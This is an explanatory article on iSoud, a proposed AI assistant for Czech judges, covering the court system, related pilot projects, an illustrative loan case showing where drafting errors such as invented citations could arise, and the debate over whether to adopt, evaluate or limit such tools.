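# iSoud, the proposed AI assistant for Czech judges

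## Czech courts and the origins of iSoud

iSoud is a proposed AI assistant for judges in the Czech Republic. A judge would upload the documents that the parties have filed in a case, and the system would return a summary together with material for writing the ruling. Roman Horáček, vice-president of the High Court in Prague (Vrchní soud v Praze), spoke about the project in October 2026 at a conference on AI in the justice system, and the Czech technology news site Lupa.cz covered it. Judges could start using iSoud within a matter of months, wrote Brejlová, in *V řádu měsíců by v Česku mohl začít fungovat nový AI systém*.

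That timetable is tentative. Brejlová stated it in the conditional and did not name a source for it. She gave no start date, did not say which court would go first, and mentioned no ministry decision, budget or supplier. According to Brejlová, Horáček believes the system will raise the quality of decisions, because judges will have more time to work on cases and look up case law, and estimates that it could free more than 229,000 hours of judges' work a year.

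According to the headline of her article, judges will use iSoud to create judgments, but according to the text, it only helps them create *podklady*, drafting material for a decision. The difference is smaller than it sounds, though, because this material can include arguments for whichever outcome the judge has picked.

### The courts and their rulings

The ordinary Czech courts form four tiers. Most civil cases start in the district courts. Eight regional courts sit above these, followed by two high courts, in Prague and Olomouc, and the Supreme Court in Brno at the top. A separate Supreme Administrative Court handles disputes between people and public authorities, and the Constitutional Court stands outside the hierarchy.

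Regional courts hear appeals from the district courts. They are also the first-instance court (the court that hears a case first) for some specialised matters, such as company disputes, unfair competition and insolvency. Only appeals in those specialised matters go on to a high court, so a dispute over an unpaid private loan goes from a district court to a regional court and never reaches Horáček's court. iSoud's makers want it to serve both first-instance and appellate judges, but Horáček, who promotes it, works at a court that in civil matters deals mainly with appeals.

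A civil case begins with a claim, in which the claimant sets out the facts, offers evidence and asks the court to order something. The defendant replies. The judge holds a hearing, takes evidence, announces a judgment and then writes it up. A party normally has 15 days from receiving the written judgment to appeal. The appellate court, usually a panel of three judges, can confirm the ruling, change it, or cancel it and send the case back. After that, a party can ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling, but only on limited grounds, mainly questions of law.

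The written ruling has a fixed shape. It opens with the court, the judges and the parties. Then comes the operative part, a few lines that state what the court orders. The reasons follow, and they usually take up most of the document. At the end the court tells the parties whether and how they can appeal. The Code of Civil Procedure lists what belongs in the reasons:

- what the claimant wanted and why, and how the defendant answered
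- which facts the court considers proven, on what evidence, and how it weighed that evidence
- why it declined to take other evidence that a party proposed
- how the law applies to the facts it found

The first item is largely a summary of filings, which a text-processing program could plausibly write. The others record the judge's own assessment. Appellate courts examine that assessment and can overturn a ruling solely because its reasons are missing or unintelligible. *Artificial Intelligence in Civil Judicial Proceedings* (Úlehlová, 2025) lists reviewability among the central issues that AI raises in court, along with accountability, judicial independence and the parties' equal chance to argue their case.

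### Language models and invented case law

iSoud relies on a large language model, an AI system that developers train on very large amounts of text and that produces new text in reply to instructions. The model builds its answer piece by piece, each time choosing a continuation that is likely given everything before it. This is enough to condense a long claim or to draft an argument in fluent legal Czech. It can also yield a hallucination, meaning false content that the model presents as fact, such as a reference to a court decision that does not exist. The slides of Malý (2025), in *Umělá inteligence v českém soudnictví*, put it compactly: AI supplies what is probable, which need not be what is true.

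Czech judges have so far encountered the misuse of AI mostly in documents that other people send them. According to epravo.cz's *Možné důsledky nesprávného použití AI v procesních podáních*, the Constitutional Court considers that citing non-existent case law can obstruct proceedings seriously enough to justify fining the lawyer personally. The article also covers a ruling of 15 October 2025 in which the Supreme Administrative Court refused to award costs after AI was misused in a filing. In a dispute that grew out of a speeding case in Liberec, a public official relied on rulings that an AI system had invented, but a court still upheld the official's decision, as Pokorný reported in *Úředník použil vymyšlené rozsudky od umělé inteligence. Soud jeho rozhodnutí přesto podržel* (2026).

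iSoud would provide judges with text generated by a language model. Other European countries are moving in the same direction. CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, lists 176 digital tools for courts, 51 of which it added in 2025. That year it also observed growing use of language models for legal research and drafting.

### From an awareness centre to a drafting tool

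Horáček founded the Centre for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence in Justice, CENDAI, at the start of 2025. It originally aimed to make court staff more aware of AI, study how courts might use it, identify the risks, and protect courts against deepfakes (convincing fake recordings or images) in evidence, according to Vrchní soud v Praze's *CENDAI získalo ocenění Projekt roku v soutěži osobnosti.ai* (2025). The court does not mention building software for judges in its description of the centre. In November 2025 CENDAI won the Project of the Year award in a competition of the Czech Association of Artificial Intelligence.

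By then some judges were already experimenting with AI. In his slides of September 2025, Malý described a range from conservatives and sceptics to very active pioneers, some of whom used "unofficial" tools. A judge who pastes a claim into a public chatbot creates risks that the court administration cannot see, so there is a case for an approved tool even before anyone measures how much time it saves.

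At a meeting of the heads of the Czech courts in Olomouc on 4 December 2025, the president of the High Court in Prague, Luboš Dörfl, presented his court's own pilot project on AI in court practice. The court intended to start the project in 2026 with Goethe University Frankfurt, to automate more of the routine work. Vrchní soud v Praze's *Tisková zpráva k výsledkům zasedání justičního grémia dne 4.12.2025* (2025) also states that the court would give the results of the test phase to the Ministry of Justice, which would judge whether and how AI could be used safely in the courts' work.

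The first products to reach the public were a database of decisions, IDatabáze, and a chatbot. The ministry and the High Court had worked on both with CENDAI and launched them as pilot projects on 13 May 2026. Until then, the state's portal of court decisions had held only rulings of district and regional courts, as Vrchní soud v Praze explains in *Dva nové AI projekty otevírají justici občanům*. IDatabáze adds high-court decisions on companies, contractual and other obligations, bills of exchange, unfair competition and intellectual property. The public sees anonymised versions, while judges see the originals and can also open insolvency decisions.

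At launch, the database held 18,121 decisions, 6,314 of them from insolvency cases, according to the slides for Vrchní soud v Praze's *Tisková konference za účasti ministra spravedlnosti* (2026). The court called the collection a basis for AI tools. Its examples were searching by context and analysing trends, not drafting. Brejlová describes iSoud and IDatabáze in the same article but does not indicate that one draws on the other, although a tool that proposes legal arguments would benefit from a reliable stock of real decisions to cite.

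The chatbot, Čenda, helps members of the public navigate court procedure. It searches official state sources before turning to a general language model, and the court stresses that it does not give legal advice. Horáček told Lupa.cz that Čenda was made in Lovable, a service that builds web applications from plain-language instructions, and that it runs on Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic. In the summer the ministry released Čenda 2.0, which is meant to recognise when a user may be in a mental-health crisis and offer to connect them directly to a helpline. The Constitutional Court also has a chatbot, for searching its own case law, and likewise tells users to verify every answer, according to Dostupný advokát's *Constitutional Court launches AI chatbot*. Errors in such services can mislead a citizen or a lawyer but do not directly enter a ruling, and in that respect Čenda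 is a poor guide to how a drafting assistant would perform.

A month later, on 16 June 2026, the High Court, CENDAI and the Judicial Academy, which trains Czech judges, held a conference in Prague called AI & Justice "One Year After". Horáček presented a system for judges there, named iSoudce ("iJudge" in English). Vrchní soud v Praze's *Umělá inteligence v justici* (2026), the press release on the event, describes iSoudce in a single sentence as a system under test that uses modern technology to support judges' work. The court did not disclose who was testing it, on what files, or with what results.

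UX4TRIAL, another project on the same programme, sounds closer to automated judgment-writing. Its researchers are working with the High Court in Prague towards a prototype that would draft decisions for an appellate court according to what its users need. Ivan Habernal of Ruhr University Bochum presented the project. The conference programme, Vrchní soud v Praze's *AI & Justice „Rok poté“* (2026), lists UX4TRIAL and iSoudce in separate twenty-minute slots with separate speakers, so they are evidently different systems.

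Habernal left the conference worried. He said afterwards that language models in the justice system were "already a real thing", and he objected to systems that laypeople had built quickly, dependence on companies' cloud-based models, severe hallucination and the lack of any rigorous evaluation. RC Trust's *AI is miles away from being a reliable tool in courts* (2026), which comes from Habernal's own research centre, does not connect these faults to particular products. His criticisms therefore can't be read as a verdict on iSoudce specifically, though it was one of the systems shown that day.

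### Whether iSoudce and iSoud are one project

Four months after that conference, Horáček was speaking about iSoud ("iCourt"). Most likely, the project changed its name or people use both names loosely. The presenter and purpose are the same, and both names follow the pattern of IDatabáze and IPoradna, the official name of the advice service behind Čenda. But the question remains open because neither the court's June documents nor Brejlová's report connects the two names.

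If iSoud is the system already being tested, the trial had been running for at least four months when Horáček announced it, and "within months" refers to the end of that trial. If iSoud is a new or broader product, there is no public record that anyone has tested it.

The link to Frankfurt is weaker still. Dörfl's plan of December 2025 named no product, and the June programme lists no speaker from Goethe University. The university is connected to UX4TRIAL through Tomáš Koref, who works on it and is a doctoral student in a joint programme of Charles University and Goethe University, as Charles University Faculty of Law's *Tomáš Koref's Remarkable Achievement* notes. The Frankfurt pilot may therefore have more to do with UX4TRIAL than with iSoud. If so, the promise to send test results to the ministry before any rollout may not cover iSoud.

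Ownership is also unclear. The June programme lists Horáček as a representative of CENDAI for the iSoudce talk, and as both vice-president of the court and founder of CENDAI for the opening panel. It is not public whether the court, the centre or the ministry would run the finished system, pay for it and be responsible for its faults.

### Courts without an electronic file

iSoud will have to work in courts that still lack a unified electronic case file. In December 2005 the government told the Ministry of Justice to prepare an electronic register of court files. Twenty years later the resulting project, eSpis, was still unfinished and six years behind schedule, according to *Digitalisation Delayed, Justice Denied?* (2025) by the League of Human Rights, a Czech non-governmental organisation. The League considers eSpis a precondition for connecting most other digital tools in the courts, including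 AI. Some speakers at the June 2026 conference warned that eSpis could be out of date before the ministry completes it.

The rest of the infrastructure is patchy. Czech courts can deliver documents through data boxes, the state's secure electronic mail, and they have used videoconferencing since the pandemic. But the Code of Civil Procedure does not allow fully electronic proceedings or provide for electronic file management or automated steps. The courts' information systems connect poorly with one another, and there is no uniform method for anonymising decisions. The League of Human Rights credits the ministry with real effort on AI in the year before its report, mostly for transcription, translation, summaries and anonymisation, and with work to bring a secured version of Microsoft's Copilot assistant into the courts. But it found no common method for using these tools and no comprehensive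 training for judges.

This helps to explain iSoud's design. With a working eSpis, an AI assistant could in principle fetch the claim, the reply and the evidence from the file by itself. Without it, somebody has to find and upload the documents, and the system has to recognise text in scanned images. A court could therefore start using iSoud without waiting for eSpis, but the model works only from what a judge or a judge's assistant chose to upload. Under the ministry's plan for 2023 to 2028, common data storage and compatible systems were instead to come first, as the groundwork for eSpis and, later, for AI tools.

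### Since October

No news of a ministry decision, a contract, a pilot court or a launch of iSoud had emerged by early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that nothing has happened. Czech public bodies must publish most of their larger contracts in a state register, but journalists might not notice an agreement there for some time. An unannounced trial among a few judges at one court might leave no public record.

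Meanwhile, the ministry has a bigger reform to manage. It wants to merge district courts and spread the work more evenly among judges, and its proposal would reduce the number of district courts in Prague from ten to four. The reform was originally due to start on 1 January 2027, but in May the justice minister, Jeroným Tejc, conceded that it might begin only as a pilot in Prague, Brno and Plzeň, or wait until 2028, according to Šedová (2026) in *The merger of the courts may be postponed*. In November, the attorney Lukáš Dořičák argued in legalweb's *Souběžně s reformou soudní mapy musí stát investovat do digitalizace a AI* that the state has to pay for digitalisation and AI at the same time as it redraws the map of the courts.

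## How iSoud prepares material for a ruling

What the public knows about iSoud's workings comes mostly from the project's own presentation, which Brejlová condensed into a single paragraph. It sets out what the system is supposed to do:

1. The user uploads the documents. For a first-instance judge these are, for example, the claim and the defendant's reply. For an appellate judge they are the ruling and the appeal against it.
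2. iSoud extracts the text. It takes text files as they are and uses AI text recognition on images.
3. It produces a summary and, where the judge wants it, material for the argument.
4. The judge chooses how to decide.
5. iSoud prepares material to fit that choice.

iSoud's makers say that the language model's provider receives only pseudonymised text, and that iSoud restores the real details in the output.

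Brejlová's description fits two rather different tools, because she mentions argument material alongside the summary and again after the judge's choice. iSoud may write arguments only after the judge has chosen an outcome, or it may first offer arguments for both sides and then develop those for the side the judge has picked.

### An invented loan case

The following case is an illustration. The people and documents are made up, and so is everything iSoud does beyond the five steps above.

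In June 2021 a woman lends an acquaintance 200,000 crowns in cash. Their handwritten contract requires him to repay her by 30 June 2022, and he doesn't. On 10 November 2025 she sues him at a district court. He raises a limitation defence, arguing that she has waited too long. A Czech creditor normally has three years to sue, and hers ran out at the start of July 2025. But she has attached to her claim a signed note from March 2024 acknowledging the whole debt. A written acknowledgement gives the creditor ten years from its date, but he says the signature is not his.

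So the case depends on a signature. If the note is genuine, he has to pay, but if she can't prove that it is, the three-year period applies and she loses.

The judge, or an assistant, uploads the claim, the reply and the attachments. The contract is a phone photo of a handwritten document, so the first error could come from text recognition. If it misread 2022 as 2023, the three-year limitation period would appear to last until July 2026. The claim would then seem to be in time even without the note, and the lender would win. The typed claim presumably gives the correct date, so iSoud would have two conflicting dates. A well-designed tool would alert the judge to the conflict. If iSoud instead picked one date and wrote a fluent summary around it, a judge who read the summary instead of the attachments would never discover the conflict.

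Next, the judge sees the summary. A good one would show that the lender wants 200,000 crowns, that both sides agree she handed over the money, that the borrower disputes the signature, and that he has raised a limitation defence. That defence is easy to miss because it may take up only one sentence near the end of a six-page reply that is mostly about the signature. Czech courts consider limitation only if the debtor raises it. If the summary omits it and the judge doesn't go back to the reply, the borrower loses a defence that he raised.

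The defence could also be missing from the upload. epravo.cz's *Kvalifikovaná výzva a rozsudek pro uznání* explains that a court can sometimes hold a hearing without first having the defendant's position in writing. If the borrower first mentions limitation in the courtroom, it appears only in the record of the hearing, which somebody has to give to iSoud.

### What the judge has to add

The hearing also matters because no one can tell from the claim and the reply whether the signature is genuine. The judge has to question the parties, perhaps hear a witness or appoint a handwriting expert, then decide whom to believe and explain that assessment in the reasons. Brejlová's examples of uploads include no hearing record or expert report, but they are only examples, and iSoud may well accept such documents. If it doesn't, the judge must write the part about the evidence without its help or describe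 the findings to it in some other way.

Researchers who test judgment-writing tend to give the model the findings of fact. *ChJGBench* (2026), a standard test for models that write Chinese judgments, supplies the heading of the case, its background and the court's findings, and the model writes the legal reasoning and the final order. In the loan case, that would mean telling the model at the outset that the borrower signed the note, after which the law is fairly easy. iSoud, as Brejlová describes it, instead starts from two filings that contradict each other on whether the borrower signed.

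After the hearing, the judge chooses an outcome. Brejlová does not say whether the judge only clicks on "grant" or "dismiss" or can also enter a reason. The outcome alone would often not be enough. Suppose the judge wants to dismiss the claim because the lender has not proved that the note is genuine. If the model is told only to support a dismissal, it might instead produce reasons based on the lender's failure to prove the loan itself, although nobody disputes the loan.

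### Errors in the legal argument

If the judge dismisses the claim, the material should explain when the three-year period began and ended, and why the note does not extend it. If the judge grants it, the material should explain why the evidence supports the signature and how the acknowledgement leads to the ten-year period.

iSoud could apply the wrong rule at this stage. Until the end of 2013, a Commercial Code with a general limitation period of four years governed Czech business contracts, and many older rulings apply it. Slovakia kept the same code after the Czechs had replaced it, and its courts write in a closely related language. A model trained on all this text might apply the four-year period to the lender's claim, which would put it in time. It might also require the borrower to prove that his signature was forged, although the lender, who relies on the note, has to prove that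 the signature is genuine. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) lists both choosing the right legal framework across jurisdictions and applying the burden of proof correctly as challenges for AI.

The model may also invent citations. Speakers at the June 2026 conference warned that generative models make up information when they can't otherwise fulfil a user's request, according to Vrchní soud v Praze. In step 5, the judge names an outcome and asks for rulings that support it. If no Supreme Court ruling quite fits, the model may invent one, with a file number in the correct format.

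A fake ruling may also come from an uploaded document. If the borrower's lawyer used a chatbot and cited a ruling that does not exist, even an accurate summary of the reply will repeat the citation, which could then pass into the argument material and the judgment. In the Liberec speeding case, which Pokorný reported, an invented ruling got as far as an official decision.

iSoud's promoters know about this problem. In July 2026 CENDAI opened an online overview of court decisions that deal with false or made-up citations, as Brejlová notes. But she does not mention any step in which iSoud would check that a cited ruling exists, so for now that work has to fall to the judge.

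### The same loan on appeal

Suppose the first judge believed the lender and ordered the borrower to pay. The borrower appeals to the regional court, writing that at the hearing he asked for a handwriting expert and the judge neither appointed one nor explained why. This is a serious complaint because the law requires that explanation. iSoud could have contributed to the mistake if it prepared the judge's material from only the claim and the reply, because that material could not have covered a request the borrower made later at the hearing.

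The user now uploads the ruling and the appeal. iSoud summarises what the district court decided and what the borrower objects to. The appellate judge chooses an outcome, and iSoud prepares material for it.

The borrower claims in the appeal to have asked for an expert, and the ruling does not mention a request. These are the only two documents that Brejlová names for appeals. The hearing record shows whether the borrower asked. The panel would also want to see the lender's response to the appeal, and probably the note. If nobody uploads these other documents, the summary can only present the borrower's claim alongside a ruling that does not address it.

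Errors from the first round can also carry over. If the ruling wrongly gives 2023 as the repayment date, a summary of that ruling will give 2023 too, unless the borrower noticed and complained. If both courts use iSoud, the appeal panel would review reasons with help from the same system that drafted them. An appeal is a good safeguard partly because different people look at the case afresh, and using a tool with the same weaknesses at both levels would reduce that benefit.

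Brejlová describes a single judge making the choice, but an appeal usually goes to a panel. The judge who prepares the case could wait until the panel has voted. Otherwise, that judge would be requesting arguments for the result he or she expects.

Drafting appellate judgments is different enough that researchers study it separately. *AppellateGen* (2026) is a benchmark for appellate judgments only, and UX4TRIAL has the same focus.

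### Four meanings of "help with rulings"

People who discuss AI in the courts often use one phrase for several jobs. Širůčková, in *Budoucnost justice*, a thesis at Charles University, mentions tools that search and summarise case law, tools that suggest the likely result of a dispute, and tools that draft the final decision. For iSoud it helps to separate four tasks:

| Task | In the loan case | Does the description of iSoud include it? |
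|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Set out what each side claims and where they disagree | Yes |
| Legal research | Find rulings on disputed acknowledgements of debt | No mention |
| Proposing an outcome | Suggest that the court should dismiss the claim | No, the judge chooses |
| Writing reasons for a chosen outcome | Argue for dismissal because the judge has chosen it | Yes, as drafting material |

The strangest gap is legal research, which the Constitutional Court's chatbot does. Asked whether the police may search a home without a warrant, the chatbot answers that they generally may not, explains the principles and exceptions in the court's case law, and links to the decisions, according to Verfassungsblog (2026). Readers can follow the links to check the answer. *Retrieving Semantically Similar Decisions under Noisy Institutional Labels* (2025) notes that searching for similar decisions takes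 up a large part of the work of that court's judges, clerks and analysts. The paper compares ways of automating the search by converting each decision into a list of numbers, so that a computer can find others close to it in meaning. The absolute scores were low, which the paper attributes to inconsistent labels in the court's database and a demanding evaluation standard, but it still considers the methods useful.

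Horáček expects iSoud to leave judges more time to search case law further, which suggests that they would still do most of the searching themselves. But the system can hardly write a legal argument without using some law. If it doesn't look up rulings, it has to rely on what the model retained from its training, which is where invented citations come from. A version of iSoud that doesn't look up rulings would therefore need more checking than one that links each proposition to a real decision.

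The description is clearer about proposing an outcome, which iSoud leaves to the judge. By contrast, *JUSTICE* (2026), a research system for writing Chinese judgments, retrieves relevant articles of law and the judgments in similar past cases, forms a preliminary conclusion from them, and then drafts the document. In the loan case, such a system would propose which party should win. iSoud could still point the judge towards a result if its summary omitted the limitation defence or its argument material was much stronger for one side.

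The fourth task sets iSoud apart from an ordinary summariser. Material that argues for the chosen result is close to a first draft of the legal part of the reasons, and a busy judge could use much of it unchanged. There is a separate dispute about how choosing the outcome before preparing the arguments affects the decision.

### What is still undisclosed

Neither Brejlová's article nor the High Court's published documents give the following details:

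- Which language model iSoud uses. The reference to a provider suggests that an outside company supplies it. The public chatbot Čenda was built on Claude, but that does not settle what a tool for confidential court files would run on.
- Whether iSoud can search a database of case law. Even a link to IDatabáze, which Vrchní soud v Praze intends to make judges' decisions faster and more consistent, would not be enough for the loan case, where the rulings that matter most come from the Supreme Court.
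- How anyone has tested it. The court has published no error rates and no comparison with judges working unaided.
- What it costs to build and run.
- Which body is responsible for it, and could withdraw it if it works badly.
- Which types of case it covers. A claim and a defendant's reply are typical of civil disputes, and Horáček is the High Court's vice-president for civil matters, according to Vrchní soud v Praze. At the June conference a different speaker, from the Ministry of Justice, dealt with AI in criminal cases. A civil start is therefore likely, but nobody has confirmed it, and a simple unpaid loan needs much less from the system than a company dispute with thousands of pages of evidence.

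## Three views on giving judges this tool

Little about iSoud is public, so people who take a position on such tools mostly argue from general convictions about AI in courts. Horáček, the only one whose position is about iSoud itself, wants judges to have it soon and to stay in control of it. Ivan Habernal, who is developing a drafting prototype with the same High Court, wants rigorous evaluation before courts rely on such software. Several legal scholars want to keep AI out of the core of judging, because of the right to a fair trial or the nature of judging.

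### What the June panel agreed on

The opening panel of the June 2026 conference discussed whether Czech justice is ready for AI. The panelists were Horáček; the justice minister, Jeroným Tejc; the president of the Supreme Court, Petr Angyalossy; the head of the Czech Chamber of Commerce, Zdeněk Zajíček; and the government's commissioner for AI, Lukáš Kačena. According to Vrchní soud v Praze, they agreed that AI can help considerably with administrative and analytical work but cannot replace the courts' decision-making or a judge's responsibility for a ruling.

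They also agreed that the final decision on the parties' rights and duties must remain exclusively with judges, who can't pass responsibility to a tool or its supplier. Speakers said users must check the output thoroughly and know how to phrase a request and assess the results critically.

iSoud, as its makers describe it, already meets the panel's condition that judges make the decision, because the judge chooses the outcome. A far more intrusive system could also meet it, for example one that recommended a result and wrote the whole ruling for a judge to approve. The panel did not say whether arguing for an outcome the judge has picked is analytical work, which it welcomed, or part of the decision, which it reserved for judges.

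According to the programme from Vrchní soud v Praze, Habernal opened the practical session after that panel and did not sit on the panel itself. But his research centre, RC Trust (2026), also stresses that judges remain responsible for legal decisions, so his dispute with the promoters of court AI is about something else.

### Introduce it soon, under the judge's control

According to Brejlová, Horáček argues mainly that judges will use the time they gain to make better decisions. This argument rests on several assumptions.

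For the tool to improve rulings, part of writing them has to be work that a program can do, and summarising the filings plausibly is. The judge must also be able to check the program's text faster than he or she could have written it, and Horáček's estimate of the hours saved depends on how much faster. Finally, the judge has to spend the time saved on the harder parts of the case, such as looking for the Supreme Court ruling on who must prove a disputed signature. If the court's management assigned more cases instead, parties might get their rulings sooner, but the promised improvement in quality would shrink or disappear.

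Supporters also argue that the judge stays in control, because iSoud prepares material to match the judge's choice, much as a human assistant drafts on instruction. Czech judges already have assistants who summarise files and prepare drafts, and the judge who signs a draft answers for it. Supporters can reasonably ask why a program's draft should be different, provided the judge reads it with the same care.

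Horáček thinks AI threatens trust in the justice system but that its benefits prevail, according to the headline of an earlier Lupa.cz interview that Brejlová links to. His centre, CENDAI, studies such risks and keeps the public overview of invented citations. Supporters could add that refusing to use AI gives a court little protection, since forged recordings and fictitious case law reach it from outside anyway. Judges who know the technology may be better at spotting both.

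The drafting tool is also part of a longer plan. Horáček had earlier told Lupa.cz about his ideas for databases, advice services and the preparation of judges' decisions. IDatabáze and Čenda are already running, and iSoud would add the preparation of decisions.

Another argument for moving soon, which Brejlová does not attribute to Horáček, is that judges already have other AI tools. The ministry's IT department launched Copilot Chat, a general-purpose chatbot, for the justice sector on 20 February 2025, as Vrchní soud v Praze (2026) told an association that had filed a freedom-of-information request. Some judges also use the unofficial tools that Malý mentioned. A system that replaces names automatically and makes the judge choose an outcome could be safer than those, even with faults. And if iSoud works as Horáček expects, every year of delay deprives judges and the people whose cases they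 decide of its benefits.

### Evaluate it first

Habernal agrees that language models have arrived in the courts, and this worries him. He leads a group at Ruhr University Bochum that works on legal language processing and on protecting private data in language software. His reaction to the June conference was that "we must do better". RC Trust emphasises that he is not rejecting AI in justice. The centre argues that if courts are already testing or using these systems, their adoption must be based on research, evaluation, documentation and accountability. Errors in law can affect people's rights and obligations, and their trust in institutions.

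He complains about cloud models, hallucination, missing evaluation and systems built by laypeople. Each complaint is a separate reason to test a system before judges depend on it.

Evaluation matters because live demonstrations, like those the June audience saw, are weak evidence. They can show that a system can produce a good text, but not how often it produces a bad one. If a drafting tool omitted a party's defence in one file out of fifty, a presenter could run a dozen demonstrations and still have a 78% chance of never seeing the fault. A judge who used the tool on five files a week would encounter it about once every ten weeks, and might not notice.

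Habernal presumably uses "laypeople" to mean people without training in language technology, which would include most judges. Such people can now build an application by describing it in ordinary words. It may look finished after a few days, long before anyone has tested it on a handwritten contract, a defence first raised at the hearing or a precedent under a repealed code. There is no public account of who programmed iSoud or how, so it is impossible to tell whether this criticism applies to it.

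Relying on a company's cloud model raises questions of confidentiality. It also means that test results can become outdated, because the supplier can change or withdraw the model. Judges may be using a different model in the autumn from the one tested in the spring, and the court can't inspect it to find out what changed. A court that ran a model on its own servers could at least keep using the version it had tested.

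The usual answer to hallucination, which the June panel also gave, is that a human will check the output. Researchers could test this checking as well as the software by giving judges drafts with planted errors, including invented rulings, and counting how many they catch under normal time pressure. Until someone does this for a given tool, the claim that busy judges will check its output remains a prediction.

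RC Trust calls for evaluation that reflects real legal workflows but does not set out a protocol. A reasonable test of iSoud might use several hundred closed civil files. The system would prepare material for each file, and assistants would prepare the same material by hand. Judges would then mark omissions, wrong rules and false citations without knowing which version they were reading. The court would decide beforehand what error rate it could accept and would publish the results.

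Such a test still needs a standard for what counts as a mistake, and lawyers often disagree on that. Habernal is also working with Tomáš Koref on this problem, in a project on the boundary between correct and incorrect judicial decisions and the most common kinds of error.

JUDGEASSIST, a project based in Ireland, sets a stricter condition. It studies AI tools that assist judges with their decisions, and runs from 2026 to 2031 with €2 million from the European Research Council. Trinity College Dublin's *About the Project* explains that the researchers will first develop principles, then turn them into technical standards, and use those to guide specific tools for specific courts. They want courts to introduce this technology only when judges, lawyers and the public trust it and believe that the proceedings are fair. iSoud could be several years old by then. Horáček's side can fairly reply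 that people often learn whether to trust a tool by using it, and that a court that waits for everyone's trust may wait a very long time.

### What UX4TRIAL sets out to build

Habernal is also working on an alternative, UX4TRIAL (User Experience Research for Trustworthy Retrieval, Interpretation, and Authoring in Law), a project on appellate drafting. Sabine Wehnert, a postdoctoral researcher in his group, leads it, and judges of the High Court in Prague take part. The researchers study how judges and their assistants work and reason, and want to design AI that helps with arguments from earlier cases.

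*Building Applications with Purpose* (Wehnert, 2025) describes a general cycle for designing legal software that starts with the users, without reference to UX4TRIAL. Developers study the users' tasks, goals and surroundings and turn what they learn into requirements. They add requirements that come from law and from values such as accessibility and responsibility. Then they build a prototype, evaluate it, collect feedback and, if necessary, repeat the cycle. In one of the paper's examples, TENJI, user research showed that law researchers valued explainable search results because they wanted to be sure of finding all the relevant documents.

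A researcher following this method might watch an appellate judge prepare the loan appeal. The judge might open the hearing record first, to check whether the borrower really asked for a handwriting expert. That would give the developers a requirement that the system ask for the hearing record before it drafts anything about the request. Brejlová's examples of uploads to iSoud don't include the hearing record, and user research is a good way to find out whether that gap matters.

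Wehnert's doctoral thesis adds a second idea. She extracted and structured knowledge from legal textbooks and linked it to statutes and case law, so that lawyers could search it more transparently. RC Trust's *Building Legal AI People Can Actually Trust* (2026) explains that her work moves from "explainable" towards "justifiable" AI. An explanation may only describe why the software returned a result, but a lawyer also has to be able to assess whether the result is well founded. If a system suggested an old ruling for the loan case, it could explain that the ruling contains the phrase "acknowledgement of debt", but that would be of little use. To support a justification, it would show the passage on the burden of proof, the provision the court was interpreting and relevant textbook commentary.

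The contrast with iSoud is easy to exaggerate. Horáček is a judge who knows the work first-hand, and he may have consulted many colleagues. UX4TRIAL was still preparing its prototype in June 2026, so nobody can yet say that its method produces a better tool. User research also does not measure accuracy by itself, since judges could be happy with software that occasionally invents a ruling. To meet Habernal's own standard, UX4TRIAL will have to count errors as well as study users. Habernal has an interest in the matter too, because trustworthy language technology is his field and his group is developing a drafting tool with the same court.

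Supporters of evaluation could ask the High Court in Prague to send the ministry test results for iSoud, as it promised to do for its planned pilot with Goethe University.

### Keep AI out of the core of judging

Scholars who defend the core of judging write mostly about machines that would replace the judge. Elisabeth Paar, a legal scholar at the University of Graz, makes a detailed case of this kind in "404 Justice Not Found", a 2026 article in JIPEL, a law journal at New York University. She is responding to the American law professor Eugene Volokh, who asked in 2019 what would happen if an AI program could write judicial opinions. Paar accepts that experts may struggle to tell a machine's opinion from a judge's, but she denies that this makes the machine fit to judge.

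Her argument begins with the task of judges in a democracy under the rule of law, which is to administer justice in the name of the state. They resolve disputes through a set procedure and apply legal norms to facts they have established. Any candidate for this job needs social skills to find the facts, legal skills to assess them and the ability to justify the result.

Paar then argues that AI falls short on every one. To find facts, a judge has to communicate with parties and witnesses, partly without words, as when the borrower denies that the signature is his. In her view, software can process speech or classify facial expressions without understanding either. Legal assessment is difficult because the judge uses the facts to find a rule, and the rule determines which further facts matter. Judges also have to interpret ambiguous words and exercise discretion. Finally, she distinguishes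 an explanation of how a model reached its output from the reasons a judge gives to justify a decision.

Paar's argument depends most on the premise that these are differences in kind. She holds that whether a text is a judicial opinion depends partly on how the judge reached the decision and whether the judge understands the reasons for it. She traces this to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in accordance with it. A pupil who copies the right answer to a sum has behaved in accordance with arithmetic without doing any. If AI judges are like that pupil, better models will not remove the difference. A state that wanted AI judges would have to rethink the role of the judiciary in a democracy, and with it law itself.

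Better performance alone can't refute an argument of this form. But the argument depends on a contested idea of understanding, and someone who thinks understanding consists in what a system can do will reject the argument.

Much of Paar's argument also doesn't apply to iSoud, because a human judge would still hear the witnesses, weigh the evidence and choose the outcome. Her point about reasons is more of a problem for the project. Suppose the judge selects "dismiss" and the model writes a legally sound argument for dismissal. If reasons are judicial partly because of how the judge reached the decision, that argument may not contain the judge's reasons for dismissing the claim. This extends Paar's premises to a kind of tool she wasn't criticizing, but it is probably the best objection in principle to iSoud's final step.

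*404 Justice Not Found* is about the judge's abilities, while other scholars start from the person in front of the judge. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal. *AI in the Courtroom*, a book chapter on AI that would replace judges in resolving disputes, interprets that right through human dignity. In this view, a machine can dehumanise people by failing to hear them, or by denying them human judgment and empathy. The chapter concludes that courts should keep human judges at the core of the process. iSoud would do so, but the borrower could still complain that the court had not heard him if the judge missed his limitation defence because the summary left it out.

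Andrej Krištofík of Masaryk University in Brno writes about systems closer to iSoud and reaches a milder conclusion. In *Využitie podporných systémov založených na umelej inteligencii v justícii* (2025), he asks whether decision-support systems violate the right to a fair trial. He takes up concerns about undue influence on judges and about their independence and impartiality, raised by legal scholars and by the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe, which represents the continent's lawyers.

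His key example is COMPAS, American software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In *State v. Loomis*, a defendant objected that the judge had considered his COMPAS score at sentencing even though the software's maker kept its method secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could use the scores if they came with warnings about their limits and did not determine the sentence.

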